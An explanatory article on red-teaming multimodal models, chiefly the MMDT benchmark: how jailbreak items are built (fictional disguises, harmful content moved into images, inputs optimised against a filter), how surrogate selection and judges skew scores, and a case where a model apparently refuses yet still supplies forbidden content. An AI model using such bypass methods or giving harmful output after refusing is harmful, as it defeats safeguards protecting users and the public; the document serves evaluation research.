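# Red-teaming multimodal foundation models: how test scenarios are built and which failures they reveal

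## The models, the attacks and the tests

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and other people then use for many purposes. A multimodal foundation model works with more than one medium, most often text and images. An image-to-text model takes images and text and answers in text. For example, a user might give it a photograph of a receipt and ask for the total. A text-to-image model produces an image from a written prompt.

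Red-teaming a multimodal foundation model means testing it with inputs designed to make it fail. The term comes from military exercises, where a "red team" plays the enemy. In *MMDT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eighteen models this way for forbidden content, invented details, bias, disclosure of private information and mistakes on odd-looking pictures. How a model fails depends partly on how it is built.

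### How an image-to-text model works

Most image-to-text models have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that records what the patch looks like. A projector, a small network, converts the embeddings into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted embeddings and the user's question and produces an answer piece by piece. According to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the most popular encoders are CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT. CLIP, the best known, was trained on captioned images to give a picture and its description similar embeddings.

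Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the arrangement as a formula. The encoder $E$ maps an image $x$ to patch embeddings $V = E(x)$, the projector $P$ maps those to $Z = P(V)$, and the language model $f$ gives the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$:

$$p(a \mid x, q) = f(a \mid [Z; \mathrm{emb}(q)])$$

Here $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ is the question in the language model's own word format, and the square brackets mean that one sequence follows the other. The language model processes the patches as if they were words. In the model that Lee and colleagues assembled, the encoder has about 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers), the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion.

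Developers can join the parts in more than one way. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how developers built LLaVA, an open model with a later version included in MMDT. They started with a CLIP encoder and a chat model that were already trained. At first they trained only the projector, using captioned images, until the language model could reproduce a caption from the converted patches. Lee and colleagues note that developers of most current models train the encoder and the language model together.

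Models learn to refuse forbidden requests through safety training. The developer trains the model on such requests paired with refusals, or has people rate its answers and adjusts the parameters towards the answers they prefer. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, inherited safeguards from the text-only model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety report published with the model. OpenAI added further safety training data and found in internal tests that GPT-4V refused forbidden requests in text as well as the text-only model did. That result does not cover requests made through pictures, and Xu and colleagues built part of their safety tests on the suspicion that safety training may have affected only the language model.

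Measurements by Lee and colleagues help explain the suspicion. They compared the average image patch with the average word inside their model, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. The figure was 0.02 on entry, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77, near the end. So a picture of a thing and the word for it start out as very different inputs, even if they converge later. Lee and colleagues did not test whether this weakens refusals, and their language model had never trained on images, so the gap may be smaller in other models.

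The size of the language model also affects a different failure, answering without using the picture. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images, random guessing scores 12.2%. Lee and colleagues' model scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. A fluent, correct answer is therefore rather weak evidence that the model used the picture.

### How a text-to-image model works

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion, a widely used open text-to-image model, to explain the usual design. A text encoder, often the one from CLIP, turns the prompt into embeddings. A generator then produces a compressed version of the image, and a decoder expands it into full-size pixels. The generator works by diffusion. It starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt's embeddings.

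The generator's architecture has changed since 2022. Early systems used a network called a U-Net, which receives text through a separate channel. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) reports a shift to diffusion transformers, many of which process text and image together in the same layers. The separate text channel made it fairly easy to intervene on a single unwanted concept, so safety methods designed for U-Nets need to be retested on the newer generators.

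Nothing in the removal of noise corresponds to a refusal. Given a prompt, a generator produces some image, and developers have to add the safeguards. *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) sorts these into filters outside the model, training that suppresses unwanted content, and guidance applied while the noise comes out. Commercial services stack several of them. For DALL·E 3, which OpenAI offered inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists the following:

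- refusals by ChatGPT before any prompt reaches the generator
- a classifier that checks the user's messages, and blocklists of terms
- rewriting of the prompt, for instance to remove the names of public figures
- a classifier that checks the finished image and can withhold it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the same basic safeguards as before: refusals before generation, a check on all input text and images, and a check on the output image. The main change is that one multimodal model, trained to reason about intent and policy, now does both checks.

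A test result therefore applies to the whole service, of which the generator is only one component. OpenAI's red-teamers tested DALL·E 3 through both ChatGPT and the developer API, and OpenAI warned that the two routes had partly different safeguards and could give different results. A person who downloads an open model can run it without any filter.

### Red-teaming and ordinary benchmarks

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of items with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models from different years or different companies. In red-teaming, a tester searches for failures, using each response to decide what to try next, and a single serious failure can justify the whole exercise. OpenAI used both methods on DALL·E 3. It compared versions of the system on fixed sets of prompts, some from early users and some written by GPT-4. It also ran red-teaming, which it described as an exploration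 of capabilities that might change the risks and expressly not as a full assessment of them. A red team that finds no failures therefore has not shown that a model is safe.

Standard benchmarks and adversarial tests can rank the same models differently. In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard benchmarks but more vulnerable to jailbreaking prompts, which are inputs written or optimised to obtain output that the safety rules forbid. They suggest that this is because GPT-4 followed instructions more precisely, including misleading ones.

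MMDT combines red-teaming with a fixed benchmark. Xu and colleagues used red-teaming methods, some of them automated, to create difficult items, then gave the same items to every model. This makes the models' results comparable, but nobody adapts the items to the model under test, as a determined attacker would. Because the items were designed to be difficult, the scores measure how often a model fails on hard cases and are a poor guide to how often it fails in daily use. OpenAI gives the same caution about its own figures for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which come from prompts written to provoke violations.

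### Three kinds of difficult input

A disguised request is an attack in which the user asks for something forbidden in a form that the model or its filters may not recognise, though an attentive human reader would still understand it. Familiar disguises include putting the request into a fictional setting and moving the objectionable part from the text into a picture. In red-teaming DALL·E 3, OpenAI also found what it calls visual synonyms, which are harmless words that describe a forbidden picture.

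A program produces an optimised input by changing a prompt or an image in small steps and keeping the changes that bring a model the attacker can access closer to failing. To a person, the result may look like a string of odd characters or an ordinary photograph. An attacker who wants forbidden output will normally submit the input personally. An attacker who wants the model to make a mistake, such as describing a bicycle as a bench, can tamper with a picture and leave an unsuspecting user to submit it, in which case the user is the victim.

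An honest but unusual input involves no attacker. For example, the photograph may be blurred, the picture may be a watercolour, or the prompt may use old-fashioned English. Xu and colleagues also assume no attacker when they define hallucination as output that departs from what one would expect although the input is clear, free of adversarial noise and understandable to a human. Some of their test items stretch this definition a little, because a tester wrote them to mislead the model by asking about objects that the picture does not contain. But people often make the same mistake in good faith, so these items are still a fair test of honest use.

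The distinction has practical weight, because a filter that catches suspicious requests does nothing for the owner of the watercolour.

### The six perspectives

Xu and colleagues divide trustworthiness into six perspectives, meaning aspects that they test separately.

Safety covers content that the rules forbid. The MMDT list for text-to-image models has 36 categories of such content, including alcohol, company logos and gambling, so a prompt for a picture of a roulette table falls under safety.

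Hallucination is output that does not match the prompt or the picture. Asked for two cups on a shelf, the model draws three.

Fairness tests check whether gender, race or age affects the output where it should not. If a model is given the prompt "a portrait of a doctor" fifty times and produces fifty men, it has failed. Xu and colleagues also count the opposite error, which they call overkill fairness, where the model produces a historically inaccurate picture for the sake of diversity.

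Privacy covers two different risks. A text-to-image model may reproduce material from its training images, and an image-to-text model may infer personal facts from a user's picture, such as the city where someone photographed an ordinary street.

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to give the right answer when someone has deliberately altered its input. For example, a tester adds a faint, computed pattern to a photograph of a cat and checks whether the model still answers "cat".

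The last perspective is robustness to unfamiliar inputs, or out-of-distribution robustness. For example, the tester turns a photograph of apples into an oil painting and asks the model how many apples there are. Strictly, "unfamiliar" means unlike the training data. The developers of the DALL·E and GPT models do not publish theirs, so Xu and colleagues acknowledge having to guess what would be unfamiliar to those models.

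The perspectives only partly match the kinds of input. Safety items include disguised and optimised requests, along with some quite open ones. Honest but unusual cases appear mainly in the tests of hallucination and unfamiliar inputs. Fairness and privacy do not fit these kinds of input well. A prompt for a doctor's portrait is simple, and the failure shows only when someone compares many outputs. The street photograph is ordinary too, and whether the question about it is an attack depends on what the person asking intends to do with the answer.

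### From DecodingTrust to MMDT

DecodingTrust, the text-only forerunner, appeared in June 2023 and focused on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It covered eight perspectives: toxicity, stereotype bias, adversarial robustness, unfamiliar inputs, misleading examples in the prompt, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a retrospective on six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, places DecodingTrust among the first broad evaluations of proprietary models.

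Nine of its authors later worked on MMDT, which came out in March 2025 and appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The move to images changed the list of perspectives. Hallucination is now a separate perspective, safety replaces toxicity and covers a much wider range of content, and stereotypes come under fairness. Machine ethics and misleading examples are no longer separate perspectives.

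Xu and colleagues call MMDT the first unified platform of its kind, but their comparison with five earlier benchmarks supports a narrower claim. One of the five, MultiTrust, already covered all six perspectives for image-to-text models, but none of them tested text-to-image models as well. Amazon gave a grant towards the work, and three Amazon models are among those tested. Two of them have the best average in a perspective among models of their kind, Nova Canvas in safety and Nova Pro in hallucination. The benchmark is public, so others can check the rankings.

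| | Closed: available only through a service | Open: anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image (8) | DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 (OpenAI); Nova Canvas (Amazon) | Stable Diffusion XL, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, Openjourney v4, DeepFloyd-IF, Flux-Dev |
| Image-to-text (10) | GPT-4V, GPT-4o (OpenAI); Gemini Pro 1.5 (Google); Nova Lite, Nova Pro (Amazon) | LLaVA-NeXT, CogVLM, InternVL2-8B, Mini-InternVL, Llama 3.2 Vision (Meta) |

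All eighteen models date from 2022 to 2024. *From Interpretability to Control* describes DecodingTrust and similar frameworks as snapshots of a single moment, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own results. Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) have since extended the method to video in *VMDT*, but the models have changed faster. In the month MMDT was released, OpenAI introduced image generation built into GPT-4o, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) calls significantly more capable than the DALL·E 3 series. ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 have followed. Current image-to-text models include Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues reported using Kimi K3 to write questions and answers from pictures, and GPT-5.6 Luna to solve competition-style mathematics problems from images of the text.

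## How a test scenario is built

MMDT's results depend heavily on which items Xu and colleagues put in. The full construction has seven steps:

1. Choose a perspective, such as safety.
2. Write a taxonomy, which is a list of the risks or tasks to cover.
3. Define scenarios, the ways in which the items will be difficult.
4. Generate candidate items.
5. Give the candidates to surrogate models and keep those they fail. A surrogate is an accessible model that helps the tester create or select items.
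6. Check the items by hand.
7. Run the target models, which are the ones under test, and score their responses.

Few perspectives follow all seven steps in this order, and surrogates serve different purposes in each perspective. The totals for hallucination and image-to-text privacy are sums of the counts that Xu and colleagues give for each scenario.

| Perspective | Text-to-image items | Image-to-text items | Use of surrogates |
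|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,080 | 1,170 | to optimise the jailbreaking inputs |
| Hallucination | 2,900 | 2,900 | to select items |
| Fairness | 1,776 | 12,232 | none |
| Privacy | 994 | 2,614 | none |
| Adversarial robustness | 2,848 | 1,948 | to create and select items |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 800 | 960 | to select items |

### A worked example: the safety set

Xu and colleagues assembled the text-to-image taxonomy from the acceptable-use policy of Stability AI (the company behind Stable Diffusion), the content categories of the moderation company Hive, and two research benchmarks, HEx-PHI and AIR-Bench 2024. The taxonomy has 36 categories in 11 broad groups. For image-to-text models, they took 13 categories from the two benchmarks.

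Companies differ in what they forbid, so when a test borrows their rules, a developer that permits pictures of wine may do badly in the alcohol category without breaking any rule of its own. The list also has six categories for violence and weapons, including guns, knives and blood, but only one for child sexual abuse material. Every category has the same number of prompts, so violence and weapons together count six times as much in the average score.

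Testers give a text-to-image model each request in plain form, in a disguise such as a fictional setting, and in a version that a program has optimised to get past a filter. They give an image-to-text model instructions written inside a picture, requests that show the objectionable object only in a picture, and ordinary written requests paired with an optimised image.

GPT-4 drafted the plain text-to-image prompts, ten for each category. The researchers inspected them and regenerated any that were not in fact harmful. For the image-to-text set they started from HEx-PHI, which has thirty harmful requests in each of eleven categories, and used AIR-Bench to extend the list to thirteen. The totals are then simple products of categories, requests and scenarios:

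$$36 \times 10 \times 3 = 1{,}080 \qquad\qquad 13 \times 30 \times 3 = 1{,}170$$

In the introduction to the same paper, Xu and colleagues give the number of categories as 30 and 11. Those counts would produce 900 and 990 items, but the introduction also gives totals of 1,080 and 1,170, so the correct counts must be 36 and 13. HEx-PHI has 11 categories, so the sentence may be left over from a draft written before the extension.

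The set contains less independent evidence than its totals suggest. The text-to-image items are 360 requests in three versions each. About 60% of the jailbreaking versions (roughly 216 of 360) are repeats, because the researchers left a prompt unchanged if the filter used for the optimisation never rejected it. In one image-to-text scenario, all 390 requests use the same optimised image.

Scores for a single category are based on very few items. If a model produces harmful images for five of the ten plain prompts in a category, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 24% to 76%. Only a large gap between two models' scores is therefore good evidence that one is worse than the other on, say, gambling.

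### Keeping the items that models fail

Selecting items by model failure is older than multimodal models, and language researchers adopted it to remove shortcuts from their tests. *SWAG* (2018) is a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the sensible continuation of a situation. Simple models could often find the right answer in tests of this kind from the length or wording of the options alone, so *SWAG* replaced wrong options that a model rejected easily with ones that were harder for it to reject.

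*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes a lighter method called AFLite, which does not need to retrain a large model in each round. A program trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and has each one predict the answers to items outside its part. Every item $i$ then has a predictability score:

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for item } i}{\text{all predictions for item } i}$$

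The program removes items that score above a chosen threshold and repeats the procedure on the rest. The remaining items are hard for the model whose text representations the classifiers used.

Another reason to filter by model failure is that it leaves fewer items for people to check. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (2023), which extends a test for social bias, needed people to validate every final item.

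Xu and colleagues use a simpler procedure for hallucination. In the scenario they call natural selection, the photographs are ordinary ones from COCO, a large public collection of captioned pictures, and nobody has altered them. For each of five tasks, such as counting objects or naming a colour, the researchers built 2,000 pairs of photograph and question. Three surrogates answered them all, and the researchers kept the hardest 100 per task. The effect on the surrogates' accuracy was drastic:

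| Surrogate | All candidates | Selected items |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVa (Mistral) | 51.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 51.4% | 0.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 43.6% | 0.0% |

The three surrogates scored zero because of how the items were selected, so these scores tell us nothing new about them. The ten target models, which were not used in the selection, scored between 16.1% and 28.5% on the selected items. In the matching text-to-image scenario, the researchers kept 125 of 2,000 prompts per task, and the surrogates' scores fell from 43–49% to 7–12%.

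Models tend to miss the same questions. On the object-recognition questions, the three surrogates were wrong 22.1%, 20.8% and 24.1% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss about 1.1% of the 2,000 questions, or 22. The researchers found at least 100 that all three missed. Some of these are presumably hard for models of that generation, which is what a tester wants. Others may have a wrong answer key, so that a correct answer is marked wrong. Such errors are to be expected because Llama 3, a language model, wrote many of the questions and answers from the photographs' captions.

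Selection raises the proportion of such errors. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 candidates have a wrong key and that every surrogate gives the true answer to them. All 20 then count as joint failures, and their share can rise from 1% of the candidates to 20% of the 100 selected. The hand check therefore matters most after selection, and Xu and colleagues describe doing it at that stage for the hallucination set. They verified each item and its label but do not report how many they rejected.

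### What a score on selected items means

Call $F$ the event that a target model fails an item, and $S$ the event that the item is among those the tester selected. The overall failure rate on the candidates is

$$P(F) = P(F \mid S)\,P(S) + P(F \mid \text{not } S)\,\bigl(1 - P(S)\bigr)$$

MMDT measures only $P(F \mid S)$, the failure rate on the selected photographs, which make up 5% of the candidates. Amazon's Nova Pro had the best score on these photographs, 28.5%, so it failed 71.5% of them. If it fails 10% of the other candidates, its failure rate across all candidates is about 13%. If it fails 40% of them, the rate is about 42%. The published scores are consistent with either case. Even the full pool of candidates would be a poor sample of daily use, since few people ask a model to count the chairs, dining tables and refrigerators in a photograph of a kitchen.

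Ranking the models requires less evidence. Every target model was given the same 500 questions, and Nova Pro got more of them right than LLaVA did, so the comparison is valid for those questions.

Comparisons between tasks are much less reliable. In the natural selection scenario, GPT-4o scored 52.7% on counting and 14.0% on object recognition, and Xu and colleagues conclude that models do relatively well at counting. The surrogates showed the opposite pattern on the unselected candidates, scoring at most 12.4% on counting and at least 75.9% on object recognition. Selecting the hardest hundred questions for each task therefore leaves fairly ordinary counting questions but unusual object recognition questions. The models' apparent strength at counting is probably an effect of this selection, helped by a scoring rule that gives partial credit for each object counted correctly.

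The same problem affects comparisons between scenarios. In the distraction scenario, the researchers drew red boxes on parts of the photograph that were irrelevant to the question. They kept the items on which the surrogates' performance differed most between the clean and marked photographs. The target models scored between 48.6% and 70.0% on these items, and each more than doubled its score from the natural selection scenario. It is more likely that the selection rule favoured questions that were already easy than that the boxes helped the models understand the photographs. Xu and colleagues report that hallucination is comparatively mild under distraction, but it is impossible to tell from their data whether the distraction was mild or the questions were easy.

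### When the surrogate has relatives

A ranking of models can be unfair when the test items were selected for being hard. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this on four sets of questions about text. They used each of 18 language models to select hard items with AFLite, then ran the models on every selected set.

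Stronger selecting models produced harder test sets. On one dataset, where a model has to judge how two sentences relate logically, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. On the items that the strongest model selected, scores fell to between about 35% and 45%, not far above guessing. They were so close together that a handful of items could change a model's rank.

The ranking of the models depended on which model had selected the items. On the two multiple-choice datasets, the stronger models still tended to score higher, though their exact order changed. A model did much worse when it shared its pretrained base with the selecting model. Phang and colleagues also found that selection favoured items on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer, so a comparison between models may depend on the most disputable questions in the set.

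These were text models from 2021, and each set used one surrogate model for selection, whereas MMDT's hallucination set uses three. Using several surrogates should reduce the effect of each one's peculiarities, but it helps less if the surrogates resemble one another or some of the targets.

One target, LLaVA-NeXT, does have a close relative among the surrogates. The target version is built on the language model Vicuna, and a version built on Mistral helped select the items. In the natural selection scenario, where selection reduced the surrogates' scores to zero, the target version came last of ten. In the distraction scenario, where selection lowered the surrogates' scores by less than 12 points, it came sixth, ahead of GPT-4o. This pattern fits the idea that selection penalizes targets related to a surrogate. But LLaVA is also one of the weaker models, and the two scenarios test different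 things, which could also explain the pattern. The target models' scores on the unselected candidates would help distinguish these explanations, but Xu and colleagues publish those scores only for the surrogates.

In the safety set, one model, DALL·E 2, is both surrogate and target. The researchers optimised the text-to-image jailbreaking prompts against its filter and then tested the model on them. Its harmful generation rate, the share of harmful inputs whose output a judge calls harmful, rose from 12.8% on the plain prompts to 24.4%. The next largest rise was 6.4 points, for DALL·E 3, which comes from the same company. Amazon's Nova Canvas, which also rejects many prompts, rose by 1.4 points. The open models mostly had no filter to get past, so their results are little help in judging whether the overlap inflated DALL·E 2's rate. Three filtered services provide limited evidence, but the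 comparison is a reason for caution about concluding from this scenario that DALL·E 2 is unusually easy to jailbreak.

A tester can reduce the problem by choosing surrogates from model families that are not under test. Where that is impossible, it helps to publish each surrogate's failures separately, as *Keeping Up with the Language Models* does. Its readers can see that ELECTRA's weaknesses had the most influence on the set, because ELECTRA failed more of the candidates than the other surrogates did.

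### Testing what the picture adds

If a tester submits a picture with a harmful request and gets a harmful answer, the picture may have caused the failure, or the language model might have answered the same request without it. Testers cannot distinguish these cases with MMDT's safety set because every image-to-text item in it includes a picture.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) designed part of their benchmark, *MultiTrust*, around this problem. MultiTrust tests the truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy of image-to-text models. It has 32 tasks and about 23,000 image-text pairs, and its first results cover 21 models, four of them proprietary. Truthfulness includes hallucination, and robustness includes deliberately altered and unfamiliar inputs.

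Some tasks need no image, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or avoiding repeating personal details from a conversation. For these, Zhang and colleagues keep the text fixed and vary the image that accompanies it. Some images are relevant, often because Stable Diffusion generated them to match the text, and others are unrelated to the subject. If the answers change systematically, the image caused the change.

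Models became more inclined to disclose private information from the text and to reveal ideological and cultural biases when the text came with an irrelevant picture. Relevant pictures could make the risks worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding images amplifies the underlying language model's weaknesses, and that starting from a well-behaved language model is not enough.

The finding about irrelevant pictures is more troubling for ordinary use because the failure requires no attacker. A user may have left an earlier photograph in the conversation. Neither a text-only safety test nor a test made up of harmful images would catch this failure.

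MultiTrust also uses the method on factual questions. It presents the same question with a helpful picture and with a misleading one, and separately measures the answers that the picture corrects and those that it makes wrong. The separate measures help developers decide what to fix, because a model that ignores pictures and one that relies on them too much could have the same overall accuracy but need different fixes.

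The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and many were made by adding an image encoder to an already trained language model. Models trained on text and images together may react differently to an unrelated image. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) presents a successor, MultiTrust-X, which keeps the five aspects and adds methods for analysing and reducing failures.

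### How items age

A published item loses value in several ways. Developers can train on it, either on purpose or because they collected it from the web. They can also block that particular prompt while others of the same type still work. And surrogates go out of date, so an item that defeated three early models may be easy for a current one. SWAG had this last problem when it was only a year old. Phang and colleagues describe HellaSwag, from 2019, as a follow-up that used better models to do the filtering.

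Xu and colleagues worry mainly that a developer could tune a model on the released items until it passed, and that a malicious user could try the released jailbreaking prompts and images on other models. They plan to keep newly generated items private and update them periodically. They can also run their optimisation programs against newer models, so that the new items reflect those models' weaknesses. The original set remains public under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it. A high score on that set is weak evidence of safety for a model trained after March 2025, because the developer may have trained on the answers.

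When test items are private, outsiders cannot check them for wrong answer keys, repeated prompts or a bias towards some family of models. They have to trust the evaluator, which is harder when a company whose models are in the ranking helped pay for the evaluation, as Amazon did here.

An evaluator can disclose a good deal without releasing a single attack:

- the taxonomy, with the number of items in each category and scenario
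- the purpose of each scenario, with harmless examples
- the names of the surrogates, the selection rule, the number of candidates and the surrogates' scores before and after selection
- the number of items that the hand check rejected, and how often the checkers disagreed
- the exact version of each target model and the date of the test
- how often the automatic scoring agreed with people.

Readers can use item counts to check a benchmark's reported numbers without seeing its prompts. In MMDT, each image-to-text safety scenario has 390 items, but one of the rates for Mini-InternVL is 0.950, and no whole number divided by 390 rounds to that. All six of the model's safety rates would fit a set of 60 items, so Xu and colleagues may have tested it on fewer items than the other models. MMDT also lists 2,848 text-to-image prompts for adversarial robustness in the main text but 8,544 in the appendix.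 The second figure is exactly three times the first, perhaps because the appendix counts each prompt once for each of three attack methods.

For a private set, the evaluator can also publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. If someone later questions the result, the evaluator can show an auditor the file and prove that nobody has changed the items since the test. The hash doesn't reveal errors in the answer key, so someone outside the team has to read the items to find them, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

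## How responses are scored

Some items have an answer key. If a photograph shows three chairs, for example, the answer "four" is wrong. Most safety items have no key, so a judge (a model, a rule or a person) decides whether each response counts as a failure, and a formula turns those decisions into a rate. Changing the judge or the formula can change a model's score a great deal even if its responses stay the same.

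### The four rates

Suppose a tester sends $n$ harmful inputs to a model. For input $i$, let $r_i = 1$ if the model or its filter rejects the input, and $h_i = 1$ if the judge calls the output harmful. Otherwise each is 0. The bypass rate (BR) and the harmful generation rate (HGR) are

$$\mathrm{BR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1 - r_i) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{HGR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

The refusal rate is the share of inputs that the model declines:

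$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

On harmful inputs, the refusal rate equals $1 - \mathrm{BR}$, provided the tester counts a filter's error message as a refusal. On harmless inputs, it measures over-refusal.

The attack success rate (ASR) has two versions. A goal is the forbidden thing an attacker wants, and the attacker may try for it many times. With $K$ attempts at each of $n$ goals, and $s_{ik} = 1$ if attempt $k$ at goal $i$ succeeds, a tester can report either

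$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{attempts}} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{ik} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{goals}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{k}\, s_{ik}$$

The second version counts a goal as reached if any attempt at it succeeded. The two versions are equal when each goal gets one attempt. If success also means harmful output, both equal the harmful generation rate. MMDT's formulas use one response per input.

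### Few rejections and few harmful outputs

Take two invented text-to-image services, each of which receives the same 100 harmful prompts:

| | Rejected | Harmless image | Harmful image | Bypass rate | Harmful generation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 10 | 78 | 12 | 90% | 12% |
| Service B | 80 | 8 | 12 | 20% | 12% |

Across all prompts, models A and B produce harmful images equally often, although A looks far less safe if only rejections are counted, because it rejects far fewer prompts. Of the prompts that pass the filter, 60% produce a harmful image in B, compared with 13% in A, so a new way to bypass the filter would increase harmful output much more in B.

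A may have produced its 78 harmless images because it avoided forbidden content or because it misinterpreted the prompts. Xu and colleagues mention the second possibility for disguised requests, which are long and hard to follow. DALL·E 2 rejected only 12% of these requests and produced harmful images for 7%. If a model is safe mainly because it misinterprets prompts, its harmful generation rate could rise when the developer improves it, even with the same filter. Xu and colleagues therefore report both the rejection rate and the harmful generation rate.

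### A harmful generation rate above the bypass rate

A rejected input should produce no harmful output. Every item that counts towards the harmful generation rate should therefore also count towards the bypass rate:

$$h_i \le 1 - r_i \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{HGR} \le \mathrm{BR}$$

Xu and colleagues state this bound themselves. Their main safety table has 54 pairs of rates, one for each combination of model and scenario, and 53 satisfy it. The exception is Gemini Pro 1.5 on optimised images, where the harmful generation rate of 0.221 exceeds the bypass rate of 0.121.

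That scenario has 390 items, so the rates correspond to 86 harmful responses and 47 inputs that the model did not reject. If both rates describe the same responses, at least 39 of them count as rejected and harmful at once. Several things could produce this:

- The model may have opened with a refusal and then supplied the forbidden content anyway.
- The judge may have called plain refusals harmful, for instance because they repeated the forbidden subject.
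- The two rates may come from separate runs. Chance variation between runs would rarely produce a gap this large, so the model or its safeguards would probably have had to change in between.
- The researchers may have left some responses out of one rate and not the other.
- Someone may have entered the two numbers in the wrong order. The table's averages agree with the numbers as printed, so the slip would have come before the averaging.

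The published figures cannot distinguish these causes. The difference matters because a refusal followed by forbidden content is a real failure, whereas a refusal wrongly scored as harmful is not. If the harmful generation rate were 0.121, the most the bound allows, Gemini's average would fall from 0.213 to 0.180 but would still be the fourth lowest of the ten image-to-text models.

The anomaly also exposes a gap in MMDT's definitions. MMDT counts an input as rejected if it produces, for example, an error message or a black image. This definition works for image generators, but image-to-text models usually decline in words, and MMDT gives no rule for recognising these refusals.

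### Models and detectors as judges

MMDT's safety tests use GPT-4o to judge, yes or no, whether a response contains direct and explicit harmful content in a named risk category. GPT-4o is instructed not to explain its answer, so a person who disagrees with a verdict has no reasoning to examine. The instruction, as printed, also omits the user's original request, which makes it hard to judge whether a vague response helps with anything forbidden.

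GPT-4o is also one of the models under test, so it judges its own answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models favour their own output. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) describes a simple check for this, which is to subtract the average human score from the judge's average score for each model under test and see whether the difference is larger for models in the judge's own family.

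To score hallucination in generated images, Xu and colleagues use GroundingDINO, an object detector that finds objects named in text and draws a box around each one. If the prompt asks for two cups, the scoring program counts the boxes labelled "cup". For "left of" or "above", it compares the boxes' positions. The detector may miss a cup drawn in an unusual style, and its error then counts against the image generator.

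GroundingDINO is poor at recognizing attributes such as "rusty", so Xu and colleagues checked those by asking the Mistral version of LLaVA a yes-or-no question. When the same model served as a surrogate, it answered only 59.2% of the attribute questions correctly on the unselected photographs. Those questions were open-ended and therefore harder, but the score still raises doubts about the model's reliability as a judge.

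When a model is asked to generate an image containing a given word, the text-recognition tool EasyOCR extracts the text and a program checks it for the word. The results matched human judgments on 98 of 100 images. For most questions about photographs, Llama 3 compares the model's answer with a list of acceptable answers, because a correct answer may use a synonym.

### A rule that looks for "no"

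For misleading questions, Xu and colleagues use a keyword rule. Each question contains a false premise about the photograph. For example, a question might ask the colour of a bicycle that is not there. They noticed that models which catch the mistake typically use a word such as "no" or "not", so they count an answer as correct if it contains a negative word. The rule's scores matched human judgments on 93 of 100 answers.

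With 100 answers, the usual 95% confidence interval for the 93% agreement rate runs from about 86% to 97%. A larger problem is that the rate pools answers from different models. If most of the seven disagreements came from one model, the rule could often misjudge that model's answers despite being accurate overall.

The rule can reward a model for habitually saying "no". Every question in the set has a false premise, so a model that answered "No" to everything would score 100% without using the photographs. An answer such as "The bicycle is not red, it is blue" also passes, although it wrongly assumes there is a bicycle. "The picture shows only a bench" fails, even though it corrects the false premise.

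Amazon's Nova Lite scored 80.4% on these questions, and the larger Nova Pro scored 70.8%. The next best model, GPT-4V, scored 52.2%. On the misleading counting questions, Nova Lite reached 94%, while no model from another company got above 25%. Nova Lite averaged an unremarkable 38.7% over the other five hallucination scenarios. It may be good at noticing false premises, or it may use negative words more often. A tester could find out by adding an equal number of questions with true premises, because a model that always says "No" would then score 50% overall.

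### People as judges

Human labels are the usual standard for checking an automatic judge, though people disagree as well. Raw agreement can flatter them. If two people each call 90% of responses harmless, and choose which ones at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

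Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With $p_e = 0.82$, an observed agreement of 0.91 gives a kappa of only 0.5.

For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators decided whether a multimodal system should allow, refuse, warn about or send for review each of 27,819 cases. They agreed on 85.5%. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how AI models for physical environments respond to risks, had experts check specific points, such as whether the model had identified the source of the risk. They agreed almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.97 or more on every part of the response they scored. Specific questions are probably easier to agree on than general ones about what a system should do, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

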